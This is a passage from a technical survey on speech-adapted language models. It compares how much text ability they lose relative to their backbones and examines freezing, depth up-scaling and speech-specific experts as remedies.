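| Qwen2-Audio | 53.7 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| DiVA | 52.6 | 26.1 | 3.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

GLM-4-Voice and Qwen2-Audio fall short by similar amounts, but for nearly opposite reasons. On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, GLM-4-Voice lost 22.4 points with written questions and another 6.3 when the questions were spoken, while Qwen2-Audio lost 3.4 and another 25.1. A remedy for forgetting could recover at most about two-thirds of GLM-4-Voice's average shortfall and about an eighth of Qwen2-Audio's.

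GLM-4-Voice's backbone scored 98.8% on StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story, more than ten points above any other backbone in the comparison. Its training data may have contained the stories, in which case part of the loss is of memorised answers. Leaving StoryCloze out hardly affects the conclusion, since the average typed loss falls only from 13.6 to 12.9 points.

The published table also contains a sign error. It lists Qwen2.5-Omni's shortfall on spoken MMSU as -9.8, which would mean that the speech model beat its own backbone. The correct value must be +9.8, because the six shortfalls average the printed 5.0 only with that value. The cascade, which uses the same backbone, scored 67.1% with a shortfall of 3.7 points, so the backbone scored 70.8%. Adding 9.8 to Qwen2.5-Omni's 61.0% also gives 70.8%, which confirms the correction.

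### Comparing with the right text model

DiVA's developers report freezing a Llama 3 backbone, which would leave no loss on typed questions, but the released model loses 3.0 points. Cuervo and colleagues found that this model appears to come from Llama 3.1 instead, and that its weights differ from the Llama 3.1 checkpoint too. DiVA's results are therefore not evidence for or against freezing. When a model is released, anyone can check whether its backbone was kept frozen by comparing its weights with the original checkpoint.

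The models' stage of training also affects the comparison. Cuervo and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Omni, a finished assistant, with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the 3.3 points that Omni lost on typed input include any effect of instruction tuning. The loss was largest, at 6.9 points, on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model continues a passage, as base models are trained to do.

Comparing a speech model with a weaker text model than its own backbone can hide forgetting. GLM-4-Voice averaged 69.9% on typed questions, 13.6 points below its backbone's 83.5%. Measured against the older backbone of Qwen2-Audio, which averaged about 71.4%, it would seem to have lost only 1.5 points. *TADA* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between a speech model with three billion parameters and a Llama model with one billion.

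A weak backbone can also hide mismatch. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Mini-Omni, which has a backbone of half a billion parameters, scored 26.7% on typed MMSU questions. Its score fell by only two points when the questions were spoken, but guessing would give 25%, so the score could not have dropped much.

### How much the newest models retain

Developers of recent models that take in text, sound and images usually publish the models' scores on typed input beside those of a text model. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes the larger of its two models as on par with its text-only counterpart. The scores are 94.2 and 94.3 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and both are 89.7 on IFEval. But the speech model scores lower on 12 of the 14 tests, by 2.0 points on graduate-level science, 2.8 on olympiad mathematics and 5.0 on one test of long documents. In the same table, the "Flash"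 model trails its text model by much more, for example by 12.7 points on a harder test of instruction following. Those two models differ in size, so the gap can't be attributed to forgetting.

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) makes the cleaner comparison by testing the model against its own text backbone. The model scores about 0.9 points lower on average across eight tests. Its score fell from 89.1 to 82.1 on competition mathematics and from 68.3 to 63.2 on programming problems, but rose by 2.7 points on instruction following and by 5.1 on work with long documents. VoiceBench omits mathematics and coding, so it would not have shown the two largest losses. The model also learned to take in images, so the losses may not all come from audio training.

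Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, from September 2026, has the best retention figures so far. It scored higher than the text model Qwen3.8-Flash on six of nine tests and lower on three, never by more than 1.4 points. Some of these differences are too small to interpret. For instance, GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the 0.7-point drop there is one or two questions.

Qwen3.8-Flash is a sibling of the speech model, though, not the checkpoint that the speech model's multimodal training started from. The comparison shows that a finished speech model can match a finished text model, which is what users care about, but it doesn't show whether the training avoided forgetting or caused some and then repaired it. Researchers choosing between remedies need to know which of these happened.

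### When perplexity misleads

Perplexity is a tempting measure of text ability because it needs no questions and no judge. It is computed from the probabilities $p_i$ that a model gives to the $n$ tokens of a written passage:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big)$$

A perplexity of 60 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely tokens.

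In *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-Based Streaming ASR*, Takagi, Washizaki and colleagues (2026) show how speech adaptation can distort this number. They turned a small Qwen3.5 model into a recogniser that transcribes while the speaker is still talking. The model takes 12.5 steps a second, and at each step it either writes a token or produces a padding token, which means "wait". Another token marks the start of a word. Neither of these special tokens occurs in ordinary text, but on written English the adapted model gave them 56% of its probability on average.

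If the special tokens take a share $s_i$ of the probability at position $i$, then $p_i = (1-s_i)\,r_i$, where $r_i$ is the probability of the correct token among text tokens only. It follows that

$$\ln \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{raw}} = \ln \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{text only}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-s_i}$$

When the average share is 56%, the last term at least doubles the perplexity, even if the model ranks the words as before. Someone who didn't know about the special tokens would mistake the increase for forgetting.

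Even after the correction, this model predicts English text far worse than the original. Its raw perplexity on English was about 229,000, against 59 for the original, and over text tokens only it was still about 50,000. On a log scale, the special tokens account for less than a fifth of the increase. Takagi and colleagues also trained a version that makes the decision to wait separately, outside the text vocabulary. On written text, that version gave almost no probability to waiting, but its perplexity was still about 43,000.

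Perplexity can also improve while ability declines. The TADA models are Llama models fine-tuned on speech and its transcripts. They had lower perplexity than the original models on conversational text, because they had learned the style of spoken language, but they were less accurate at choosing story endings from text. A test of retention should therefore use the kind of text the backbone was trained on, and should also include questions.

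### Why speech skill needs its own score

Text retention alone is not enough to compare speech models, because a backbone with no speech training keeps all its text ability. Qwen2-Audio lost 2.2 points on typed questions and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 3.3, but Qwen2.5-Omni is 23 points more accurate on spoken questions.

Accuracy on spoken questions isn't enough either, because a cascade can do well on them using only the transcript. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* includes a control in which the model gets text instead of audio. The model did well on tasks that depend on the words and poorly on tasks that depend on the sound. Running a speech benchmark on transcripts can therefore identify the questions that require listening, which are the ones where a speech model's better results can justify a loss of text ability.

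A speech model's conversation needs testing as well as its reasoning. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the reasoning accuracy of speech-to-speech systems and how often they passed for human. Conversation tests still need a text baseline, because some failures that look like poor speaking are failures to use abilities that text models have. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) gave the same two-person tasks to speech models that can listen and talk at once and to text models instructed to reply briefly. In one decision task, the text model Qwen3-8B disclosed 74% of the reasons it had, while the speech models disclosed between 34% and 47%.

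## Freezing the backbone

The simplest way to keep speech training from damaging a text model is to freeze the model's weights and train only the parts around it. This almost guarantees that the model's answers to text stay the same. To handle speech as well, a connector must learn to turn speech into inputs that the frozen backbone treats like the matching text, and the parts outside the backbone must learn everything else that speech requires. Whether they can do so depends on how the training goes, and the evidence that they can is mixed.

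In this section, freezing means keeping the backbone unchanged throughout training. Some developers freeze it for only one stage, as in *MOSS-Speech* (2025). Others add new layers inside a frozen model, as in *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026), and removing those layers restores the original model.

### How Freeze-Omni is trained

Freeze-Omni uses Qwen2-7B-Instruct as its backbone. Its developers trained the listening side and the speaking side separately, then connected both to the backbone.

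The listening side uses an encoder of about 350 million parameters, first trained as an ordinary speech recogniser on 110,000 hours of transcribed Chinese and English speech. A connector then links the encoder to the backbone, and both encoder and connector are trained until the backbone outputs the transcript. The error signal passes back through the backbone to reach them, but the backbone's weights stay fixed.

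At this point the system can transcribe a question but doesn't answer it. The developers took 60,000 typed conversations of several turns each, replaced the answers with ones the backbone had generated, and converted the questions to speech with a synthesiser. They then froze the encoder and connector as well, and trained only a short series of vectors placed before each spoken question, which take the place of a written instruction. For the egg question, the target would be the answer Qwen2-7B-Instruct gives when the question is typed.

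To produce speech, the system uses a codec, a network that converts speech into 40 tokens a second and back again. The developers trained a decoder of about 120 million parameters to predict these tokens from text, using some 3,000 hours of synthetic speech. The training text differed in style from the backbone's answers, so they added a small network that processes the backbone's internal states while it answers and passes the result to the decoder. In a test on 1,000 replies at one sampling setting, this addition cut the character error rate of the speech from 4.64% to 3.65%.

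A small classifier determines when the system should reply. After each chunk of incoming sound, it uses the backbone's last internal state to predict whether the user is still talking, has finished and wants a response, or has finished without needing one. The developers trained this classifier along with the learned vectors. *Freeze-Omni* reports a usual delay of about 1.2 seconds before the spoken reply, including network delay.

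### When unchanged weights give unchanged answers

A model's answers depend on its input as well as its weights, so freezing the weights is not enough to keep its text answers the same. Freeze-Omni adds its learned vectors only before spoken questions, so a typed question goes through the same computation as in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Using those vectors for typed questions too, or adding a written prompt about being a voice assistant, could change the answers. The answer to a typed question can also change if it follows a spoken one, because the spoken turn is still in the context. Adding speech tokens to the output vocabulary can have the same effect, since they can take probability away from words. Finally, the weights that users download have to be the original ones, and DiVA's apparently are not.

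Within those limits, a conversation that is typed throughout and uses the original prompt is guaranteed to get the original model's answers, including its refusals and mistakes.

Hu and colleagues tested their Phi-4-MM backbone before and after attaching a speech decoder, though with spoken questions, since the backbone already accepted speech. Accuracy of the written answers went from 47.07% to 46.98% on TriviaQA and from 66.5% to 66.2% on BigBench-Audio, a test of spoken reasoning. The text computation was the same in both cases, so these differences are presumably noise. The reasoning score also moved between 66.2% and 66.4% when only the decoder's settings changed. When the team trained the backbone with LoRA on the same data, the reasoning score fell to about 53%, far too large a drop to be noise.

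### Whether speech can stand in for text

Freeze-Omni's developers claim the same level of intelligence in speech as in text, but their results support this on only one of three tests. On Web Questions, Freeze-Omni answered 44.7% of spoken questions correctly, and its backbone answered 45.1% of typed ones. The scores were 72.0% and 77.7% on Llama Questions, and 53.9% and 63.9% on TriviaQA. Mishearing probably explains part of the gap, because trivia questions are full of names and Freeze-Omni misheard 3.8% of words in clear English recordings and 9.8% in harder ones. Freeze-Omni fell even further behind on VoiceBench, but AlignChat, also trained with a frozen backbone, nearly matched that backbone, so freezing doesn't make a large gap inevitable.

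Gopal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision*, tried to train a model to follow spoken instructions without any spoken questions in the training data. They used 5,870 hours of transcribed speech in six languages, a frozen Whisper encoder, and a frozen backbone, SEA-LION, an eight-billion-parameter text model with good coverage of Southeast Asian languages.

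Their connector has 256 learned query vectors. Each one gathers information from the whole recording and becomes one input to the backbone. When all six languages shared the same queries, the less common ones suffered, so the team gave each language its own set. A small network identifies the language, with about 95% accuracy, and picks the set. Part of the training pulls the connector's output towards the backbone's input vectors for the transcript. Another part works further along:

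$$L_{\text{out}} = \lVert h_{\text{speech}} - h_{\text{text}} \rVert_2$$

Here $h_{\text{speech}}$ is the backbone's last-layer state after the recording and $h_{\text{text}}$ is its last-layer state after the transcript. The backbone computes its next-token probabilities from this state, so if the two were identical, it would begin its answer the same way whether it was given the recording or the transcript.

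GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 5. The cascade in the table uses the same backbone with a Whisper recogniser.

| Test | Backbone, typed | Cascade, spoken | Frozen speech model, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a written passage, five languages | 4.14 | 3.99 | 3.96 |
| Open-ended requests, English | 4.52 | 4.08 | 4.41 |
| Open-ended requests, Indonesian | 4.02 | 3.65 | 3.71 |
| Open-ended requests, Chinese | 4.21 | 3.95 | 3.33 |

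In English the frozen model did better than the cascade and nearly matched typed input. In Chinese it did much worse than both, although the backbone handles typed Chinese well. The amount of training speech doesn't explain this, because on the passage questions spoken Spanish scored only 0.06 points below typed input with 515 hours, while spoken Chinese scored 0.28 below with 855 hours. Gopal and colleagues point out that Chinese is the least similar to the other languages, so it gains least from sharing a connector with them.

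### Following instructions with a frozen backbone

Freezing is attractive partly because the backbone might apply any written instruction to a recording, even if speech training covered only transcription. In *AlignFormer*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested this with a frozen Phi-3.1-mini instruct model and 38,000 hours of transcribed English.

AlignFormer is a connector designed to give the backbone one vector per text token. A recognition layer labels each frame of the encoder's output with a text token or a blank. These labels show roughly where each token falls in the recording, and an attention layer merges the frames around each token into a single vector. The egg question has about eight text tokens, so it would become about eight vectors.

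After training the system on transcription alone, the team asked it to translate recordings into German, name the speaker's emotion, or choose an answer to a comprehension question. They measured the instruction-following rate, the share of replies in the requested language or format. It depended heavily on whether the recording or the transcription instruction came first in training. With the recording first, AlignFormer averaged 99% and a plain connector 86%. With the instruction first, the rates fell to 49% and 15%. In the failed cases the team looked at, the model transcribed the recording instead. Fan and colleagues suspect that the system had overfitted to the one instruction that always preceded the speech.

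The backbone's weights never changed, and it would still have followed the same instructions about a typed passage. But the connector had learned to produce inputs that made the backbone transcribe, whatever the user asked for. To the user, this looks a lot like forgetting, and freezing the backbone did not prevent it.

A reply in the right format can still be wrong. On English listening comprehension questions with three options, AlignFormer followed the format 99% of the time but got 32.5% right, about what guessing would give. When the team gave the backbone the transcript from AlignFormer's own recognition layer as text, the score was 60.1%. So the recognition layer had captured enough of the words for the backbone to answer many of these questions, but the vectors didn't carry the content in a form the backbone could use.

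### Linear bridges into a frozen backbone

The connector doesn't have to be elaborate to get words across. Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, connected a frozen Whisper-Small encoder to a frozen Gemma-3-4B with a single matrix:

$$z = \mathrm{Norm}_{\text{out}}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{in}}(h) + b\big)$$

Each encoder frame $h$ becomes one backbone input $z$. Training adjusts only the roughly two million numbers in the matrix $W$, the offset $b$ and the two normalisations, which rescale the vectors. With 960 hours of read English as training data, the backbone's transcripts had a word error rate of 2.98% on clear recordings and 7.31% on harder ones. Whisper-Small's own decoder had error rates of 4.05% and 8.36%, but it had not been trained on this collection, so the comparison doesn't show that the bridge makes a better recogniser.

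The matrix maps sounds to vectors that are far from the backbone's vectors for words. The median cosine similarity between a speech vector and the nearest text token was between 0.11 and 0.14, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For a text token and its nearest neighbour, it was 0.55 to 0.63. The backbone can evidently transcribe speech from the speech vectors, even though they lie in a part of its input space that text never uses. Its instruction tuning and refusal training took place in other parts of that space, which is a reason to test those behaviours on speech instead of assuming that they carry over.

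The team also tried to move a trained connector from one backbone to another by adding a second linear map between the two. A map fitted to the connector's own outputs worked, with a best word error rate of 3.22% on clear speech. Maps fitted only to text failed in all 113 configurations, and none of the 628,167 transcribed recordings had a word error rate below 50%. Maps fitted to one encoder's connector also failed in 14 of 16 tests with the other encoder's connector. The trained connector is specific to its backbone, although the method itself may be compatible with any text model, as *Freeze-Omni* describes it. A developer who upgrades the backbone will probably need to train the connector again.

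All of these speech tests measured transcription, which is a weak test of whether speech can stand in for text. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen3-4B and varied the speech tokens per second from 50 down to about two, while keeping the total information per second constant. At 50 tokens a second, the system transcribed and synthesised speech well but answered spoken questions badly. It answered best at 4.17 tokens a second, slightly above the 3.32 text tokens a second in their speech data. Scores at the best rate were up to four times those at the worst.

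The researchers suggest that a frozen backbone works only with inputs of roughly the length it normally receives. To test this, they stretched and compressed the vector sequences of typed MMLU questions. Accuracy stayed above 50% at 0.8 to 2.2 times the original length and fell sharply at shorter lengths. They also added a loss that makes speech and text representations more similar. Applying it at the middle layer raised the Llama Questions score from 23.3% to 30.7%, but applying it to the input vectors lowered the score to 21.7%. This fits with the linear bridges, whose vectors work without resembling text. Performance depends on how the backbone processes the speech, and making the input vectors resemble words doesn't ensure that it processes them like words.

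### Tone and emphasis

The usual objection to freezing the backbone is that the resulting system handles speech only as far as it resembles text. The backbone was not trained on speech, and with its weights frozen it can't learn what a voice conveys beyond the words. *Freeze-Omni* lists emotion and richer speaking styles as future work. When AlignFormer was tested on whether a recording contained more than one speaker, a yes-or-no question, it was right 50% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve.

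A text model can respond appropriately to an angry person when the anger is described in writing. Kang, Jia and colleagues (2024) used this ability in *Frozen Large Language Models Can Perceive Paralinguistic Aspects of Speech*. They gave the backbone a written prompt together with the user's speaking style, and trained the speech encoder until the expressive recording alone produced a matching response. They report better and more empathetic responses than several baselines. *Dual Information Speech Language Models for Emotional Conversations* (2025) describes another frozen system, which uses two adapters to separate the words from the manner of speaking.

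*FreezeEmpath* (Hong, Zhou and Feng, 2026) gives the most detailed answer to the objection. A frozen speech encoder feeds a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct backbone by two routes. A connector passes on the words, and a separate extractor condenses the tone of the recording into a single vector, which is placed after the words among a few fixed text tokens. The extractor was first trained to identify emotions on about 110,000 labelled recordings.

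Spoken requests with fitting emotional responses are scarce, so the researchers made substitutes for the next step. They paired an ordinary spoken request with an emotion label, gave the backbone the transcript and the label in writing, and kept its response as the target. In training, the words came from the spoken request and the tone vector came from a different recording with that emotion. This step lowered accuracy at naming emotions from 71.8% to 70.1% but raised the empathy score of the responses from 6.64 to 7.63 out of 10. Recognising an emotion and responding to it are evidently separate skills, and a system with a frozen backbone can learn both.

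FreezeEmpath's empathy score was also higher than those of the four other speech models compared. The best of these, OpenS2S, had a fine-tuned backbone and scored 6.58. On three sets of factual questions, FreezeEmpath averaged 57.8% with written answers, while LLaMA-Omni2 averaged 49.4%. Hong and colleagues say that LLaMA-Omni2 has the same speech-to-text structure and training data as FreezeEmpath, but that its backbone was not frozen. FreezeEmpath therefore gained emotional sensitivity without obviously losing knowledge, though the researchers don't report how the backbone scored on typed questions.

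AlignFormer's failure with voices is also partly due to its training data. When Fan and colleagues trained its connector on speech tasks, with the backbone still frozen, accuracy rose from 50% to 71.5% on the speaker question and from 31.2% to 66.1% on naming one of four emotions. Adding LoRA to the backbone raised these scores by only another 0.9 and 4.2 points, respectively. Tuning the backbone helped most on listening comprehension, which depends mostly on the words, where accuracy rose from 63.3% to 78.6%.

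Speech models in general often ignore tone, so freezing alone doesn't explain the problem. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* describes a test of 2,000 recordings in which the words suggest one answer about the speaker's manner and the sound gives another. A diverse set of models did badly and tended to answer from the words. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traced tone through several models and found that encoders pick it up strongly and connectors reshape it without removing it, but the models often don't use it.

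FreezeEmpath only partly answers the objection, because it deals only with emotion and uses one tone vector for a whole recording. If a user replies "I wanted a *soft* yolk", the stress marks a correction, but nothing in the system's training would teach it to notice which word was stressed. The method also depends on the backbone responding well when given a written description of the tone. If the backbone wouldn't, the method has no good target to train on.

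Answers that suit a listener raise a similar issue. Freeze-Omni learned to give the answers its backbone would have typed, so it would presumably read out the whole table of egg times. *Freeze-Omni* suggests fine-tuning the backbone on text in the desired style, but then typed answers are no longer guaranteed to stay the same. A developer could instead state in the backbone's text prompt that the user is listening, collect the shorter answers it gives, and use those as the targets for spoken questions. The same method worked for emotion, and it would leave typed answers unchanged.

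### Producing speech from a frozen backbone

Speech output depends heavily on whether the backbone first writes its answer as text. When it does, a separate decoder can speak the answer with modest losses. Hu and colleagues' model scored 66.2% on spoken reasoning when it answered in text and 63.4% when it answered in speech. They trained the decoder on synthetic voices, though, and claim no improvement in expressive speech. FreezeEmpath's decoder learned from emotional speech and got the best score in its comparison for sound quality and fitting tone, 7.24 against 6.15 for the next model.

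A frozen backbone does much worse without text to guide it. Ye and colleagues used a frozen backbone to produce speech tokens directly, with a small trained network predicting each token from the backbone's internal state. Their larger version, with eight billion parameters, answered 39.3% of Llama Questions correctly. FreezeEmpath, which writes text first, answered 74.7% of the same questions correctly in speech. The two systems differ in backbone and training data, but the gap is wide, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that freezing may limit performance.

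*GEPARD* (2026) describes a text-to-speech model for live dialogue whose developers had planned to freeze the backbone and train only the layers that output sound. They switched to training the backbone with LoRA after adopting text repetition, a technique that gives the backbone a new role it can't learn with fixed weights.

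## Adding trainable layers to a frozen backbone

Depth up-scaling is a compromise between freezing the backbone and fine-tuning it. Developers insert new layers between the backbone's existing ones and train only the new layers, so the model can learn about speech without changing its original weights. Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe (2026) applied this method to speech in *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*. The larger of their two models transcribed speech about as well as a fully fine-tuned one and lost about a quarter as much accuracy on text. Removing the new layers restores the original text model.

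### Starting as an identity function

A transformer layer computes corrections to its input and adds them on, an arrangement known as a residual connection. If $X$ holds one vector for each token, a new layer computes

$$H = X + A(X)\,W_O, \qquad Y = H + B(H)\,W_F$$

Here $A$ is the self-attention step, which moves information between tokens, and $B$ is the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Each step ends with an output projection, the matrix $W_O$ or $W_F$. Yano and colleagues set both matrices to zero before training. Then $H = X$ and $Y = X$, so the layer is an identity function and the enlarged model gives the same outputs as the backbone.

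A layer that starts this way can still learn. The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the first matrix is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_O} = A(X)^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial H}$$

which is generally not zero, because $A(X)$ isn't. The team copied the rest of each new layer from the backbone layer just before it, so $A(X)$ already carries useful information. The first update makes $W_O$ nonzero. The weights inside $A$ get their gradients through $W_O$, so they start to change after that.

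*LLaMA Pro* (2024) describes the same construction for teaching a text model about new domains. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) points out that LLaMA Pro's blocks start as the identity but drift away from it during training. Typed text also passes through the new layers, and training on speech recognition does not penalize them for changing the model's output on unrelated text.

### The experiment with SmolLM2

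Yano and colleagues used two sizes of SmolLM2, a small open text model. They added eight layers to the 360-million-parameter version, which has 32, and six to the 1.7-billion-parameter version, which has 24. They also added speech tokens to the vocabulary and trained their vectors, but kept the vectors for text tokens frozen. They trained on about 48,000 hours of English speech with transcripts. They deliberately left out text-only data, so the results show how well the added layers preserve the model's text abilities without it.

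The table shows the larger model's results with the new layers in place. The text score is the average of eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and the model scored 69.0% before speech training. The word error rates are for clear and harder audiobook recordings.

| Method | Trained parameters (billions) | Word error rate (%) | Change in text score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
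| Full fine-tuning | 1.87 | 2.3 / 5.6 | -32.6 |
| LoRA, rank 356 | 0.66 | 3.2 / 7.1 | -35.7 |
| New layers, interleaved | 0.66 | 2.4 / 5.5 | -8.3 |
| New layers, bottom and top quarters | 0.66 | 2.5 / 5.7 | -8.0 |
| New layers, upper half | 0.66 | 2.9 / 6.3 | -2.7 |
| New layers, middle | 0.66 | 3.0 / 6.4 | -9.6 |
| New layers, lower half | 0.66 | 2.9 / 6.3 | -10.5 |
| Speech-specific layers, interleaved | 0.75 | 2.3 / 5.3 | -6.8 |

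Guessing would score about 34% on average, because five of the tests mostly have four options and three have two. The model scored 36.5% after full fine-tuning and 33.4% after LoRA, so both methods removed nearly all the ability these tests can detect. The three-point difference between them is therefore not evidence that LoRA causes more forgetting. With interleaved layers, the model scored 60.8%, keeping about three-quarters of its original margin over guessing.

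LoRA might have preserved more text ability in this experiment with a smaller rank or a lower learning rate, though perhaps with worse transcription. The rank sets the size of LoRA's additions. Yano and colleagues chose 356 to match the number of trainable parameters in the new layers, whereas a typical rank is nearer 16. They call this choice favourable to LoRA, which is fair for learning speech, but a higher rank also allows more complicated changes to the text model. They also report only one learning-rate schedule.

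The smaller model lost much less text ability with interleaved layers. It dropped 1.9 points, or about 8% of its margin over guessing, compared with 24% for the larger model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect a backbone big enough for a modern assistant to lose less.

### Where to put the new layers

An inserted layer changes the input of every frozen layer after it. Those later layers learned to work with the backbone's original internal states, so a layer inserted near the bottom can disturb much more of the network than one inserted near the top. The text scores fit this explanation. In both models, they dropped least when the new layers were in the upper half and most when they were in the lower half.

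Speech recognition was most accurate when the new layers were spread through the whole network. Yano and colleagues suggest that this placement gives the model more capacity to adapt its representations to speech, but also interferes more with the original computation. In the larger model, moving the layers to the upper half of the network recovered 5.6 points of text accuracy, but raised the word error rate from 2.4% to 2.9% on clear recordings and from 5.5% to 6.3% on harder ones.

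Adding layers to the lower half of the backbone gave no better transcription than adding them to the upper half, and it did almost four times as much damage to the model's text abilities, so there is no reason to choose the lower half for this task.

Changing the design of the new layers helped with speech more reliably than with text. The speech-specific layers are E-Branchformers, which were developed for speech recognition. They combine self-attention, which can relate distant parts of a recording, with a convolutional branch that picks up patterns in neighbouring sounds. Only speech tokens go through this branch. In the larger model, these layers matched or beat full fine-tuning on transcription and reduced the text loss from 8.3 to 6.8 points. In the smaller model, they also improved transcription but increased the text loss from 1.9 to 2.2 points.

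The team also trained the larger model with speech-specific layers that did not start as identity functions. This version lost 7.0 points on text, compared with 6.8 with the identity start, and its word error rates were 0.2 points higher. Starting the layers as identity functions seems to help training slightly, but it accounts for very little of the text ability the model keeps.

### Removing the layers and keeping them

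Removing the new layers restores the text model exactly, because the original weights never change. This doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its text ability while the new layers are running, which has to be tested. With them running, the larger model loses between 2.7 and 10.5 points.

Developers can restore the original backbone exactly with LoRA as well as with depth up-scaling. Detaching LoRA's additions would eliminate the 35.7-point loss, if they haven't been merged into the backbone's weights. In this experiment, depth up-scaling's advantage over LoRA is a much smaller loss while the additions are still in place.

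In *An LLM Is All You Need*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) turned Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni into a model that can listen and talk at once. They kept its 30 billion parameters frozen and trained 97 million new ones, some in low-rank adapters on the attention layers. At each change of format, they also penalised the model for departing from its behaviour in the previous format. This penalty would be unnecessary if freezing the weights were enough to keep a model's output unchanged.

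Removing the new layers helps most when a user only types. If a user asks aloud how long to boil an egg, the model needs those layers to interpret the speech tokens, and they are still running when it recalls the cooking time. This user gets the model with reduced text abilities, along with any mismatch between speech and text. Yano and colleagues didn't test spoken questions, so the size of that mismatch is unknown.

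A developer could have the model transcribe the question, then remove the added layers and let the original model answer from the transcript. This is a cascade whose recogniser and text model share most of their weights, so it would preserve text ability as well as any other cascade, but it would lose the speaker's tone. It could save memory, since the recogniser adds only 0.66 billion parameters to a text model the developer needs anyway.

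Switching mid-conversation is also awkward. If the user follows the spoken question by typing "and for a soft yolk?", the original model can't interpret the earlier speech tokens, so it needs a transcript. It also has to process the conversation again, because the internal states stored while the new layers were running differ from the ones it would have computed.

*Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* adds a gate to embedding models, which turn an input into a vector that a search system can compare with others. The gate automatically disables the new parameters when the input contains no audio, so the vector is identical to the original model's. The paper limits its claim to such inputs, and calls mixed audio and text "new behavior with no base counterpart". *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models* (2026) also keeps its backbone frozen, and its exact preservation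 of "text-only performance" has the same limit. That system came close to a fine-tuned reference model on audio tasks, which makes the approach promising, but the guarantee doesn't cover most voice assistant use because the input usually includes audio.

Yano and colleagues give only a few examples of a model combining its speech and text abilities. They gave the larger model, with its speech-specific layers in place, a recording of the sentence "A cold, lucid indifference reigned in his soul." They then asked it in writing, with a few worked examples, to translate the sentence into French, simplify it or summarise it. The model had been trained only on transcription, yet it gave sensible answers to all three requests, while the fully fine-tuned model repeated the word "in". This is encouraging, because the connector-based systems of Fan and colleagues sometimes transcribed the speech regardless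 of the instruction. But the evidence is three hand-picked outputs for one sentence, and Yano and colleagues give no success rate. The study also covers only small models and one speech task, and it doesn't test refusals or conversation.

### A branch beside the backbone

To produce speech, developers can put the new layers beside the text path instead of inside it, as Hu and colleagues did with their speech decoder. The text computation then stays the same even while the model generates speech.

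The two paths also have separate memories. The text path's memory covers the whole conversation, while the speech path's memory resets with each answer. When Hu and colleagues kept the speech path's memory between answers, the accuracy of spoken answers fell from 93% in the first turn to 11% in the fourth and to zero from the fifth onwards. With the reset, accuracy from the fifth turn onwards was 73%. The text memory was the same in both versions, so the failure came from the speech path alone.

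Speech input can't be separated so completely, because the model can't answer a spoken question unless the question affects the text path.

### Giving speech its own experts

Another way to separate speech from text is to send their tokens through different weights in the same layer. Developers often do this with a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

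*MoE-TTS* (Xue, Song and colleagues, 2025) keeps the text model Qwen3-4B frozen and adds a trainable copy of its attention projections, feed-forward networks and normalisation for speech tokens. Text tokens still pass through the original layers. The system takes a text and a description of a voice, then speaks the text in that voice. Because this written input comes first and the model attends only to earlier tokens, it processes the input exactly as Qwen3-4B would, even with the speech layers in place. In a conversation, text that comes after speech would attend to the speech, so identical processing would no longer be guaranteed.

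Human raters judged how well the voices matched 40 descriptions that used metaphor and other wording unlike the training data. The system scored 3.75 out of 5, ahead of two commercial products at 3.39 and 3.30, though its sound quality was lower. This suggests that the frozen model's understanding of language carried over to speech, but the commercial systems differ in many other ways, and the team didn't train a version without separate experts for comparison.

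In *DeepTalk*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2025) report more controlled comparisons. They started with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which already has experts, and converted some of them to speech instead of adding new ones. To choose which to convert, they ran speech and text through the model and picked the experts that handled many speech tokens but few text tokens. They trained the converted experts on speech and the rest on text, then trained all of them together. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of factual questions as the number of converted experts in each layer increases.

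| Speech experts | Typed question, text answer (%) | Spoken question, spoken answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57.9 | 36.8 |
| 12 | 50.0 | 38.6 |
| 18 | 44.6 | 40.3 |
| 24 | 34.5 | 33.7 |

Increasing the number of speech experts from 6 to 18 raised the speech score by 3.5 points and lowered the text score by 13.3. With 24 experts, both scores fell. Shao and colleagues suggest that by then the loss of language ability was also making the spoken answers worse, since those depend on the model's knowledge too.

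The choice of which experts to convert for speech strongly affected accuracy. With six well-chosen experts, the model answered 46.9% of spoken questions correctly in text. Three random choices gave 25.5%, 35.5% and 35.1%, and a model with no dedicated speech experts scored 30.2%. Adding six new experts instead of converting existing ones gave 31.1%. The team attributes this low score to the new experts changing how the router distributes tokens.

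These results cast doubt on a decision in *MoST* (Lou, Yang and You, 2026), which started with the same text model and assigned half its experts to speech by their position in a list. Lou and colleagues argue that this choice is neutral because experts start out random. But the experts in a pretrained model are no longer random, and Shao and colleagues' experiments show that an unlucky choice of experts can be worse than having no speech experts at all.

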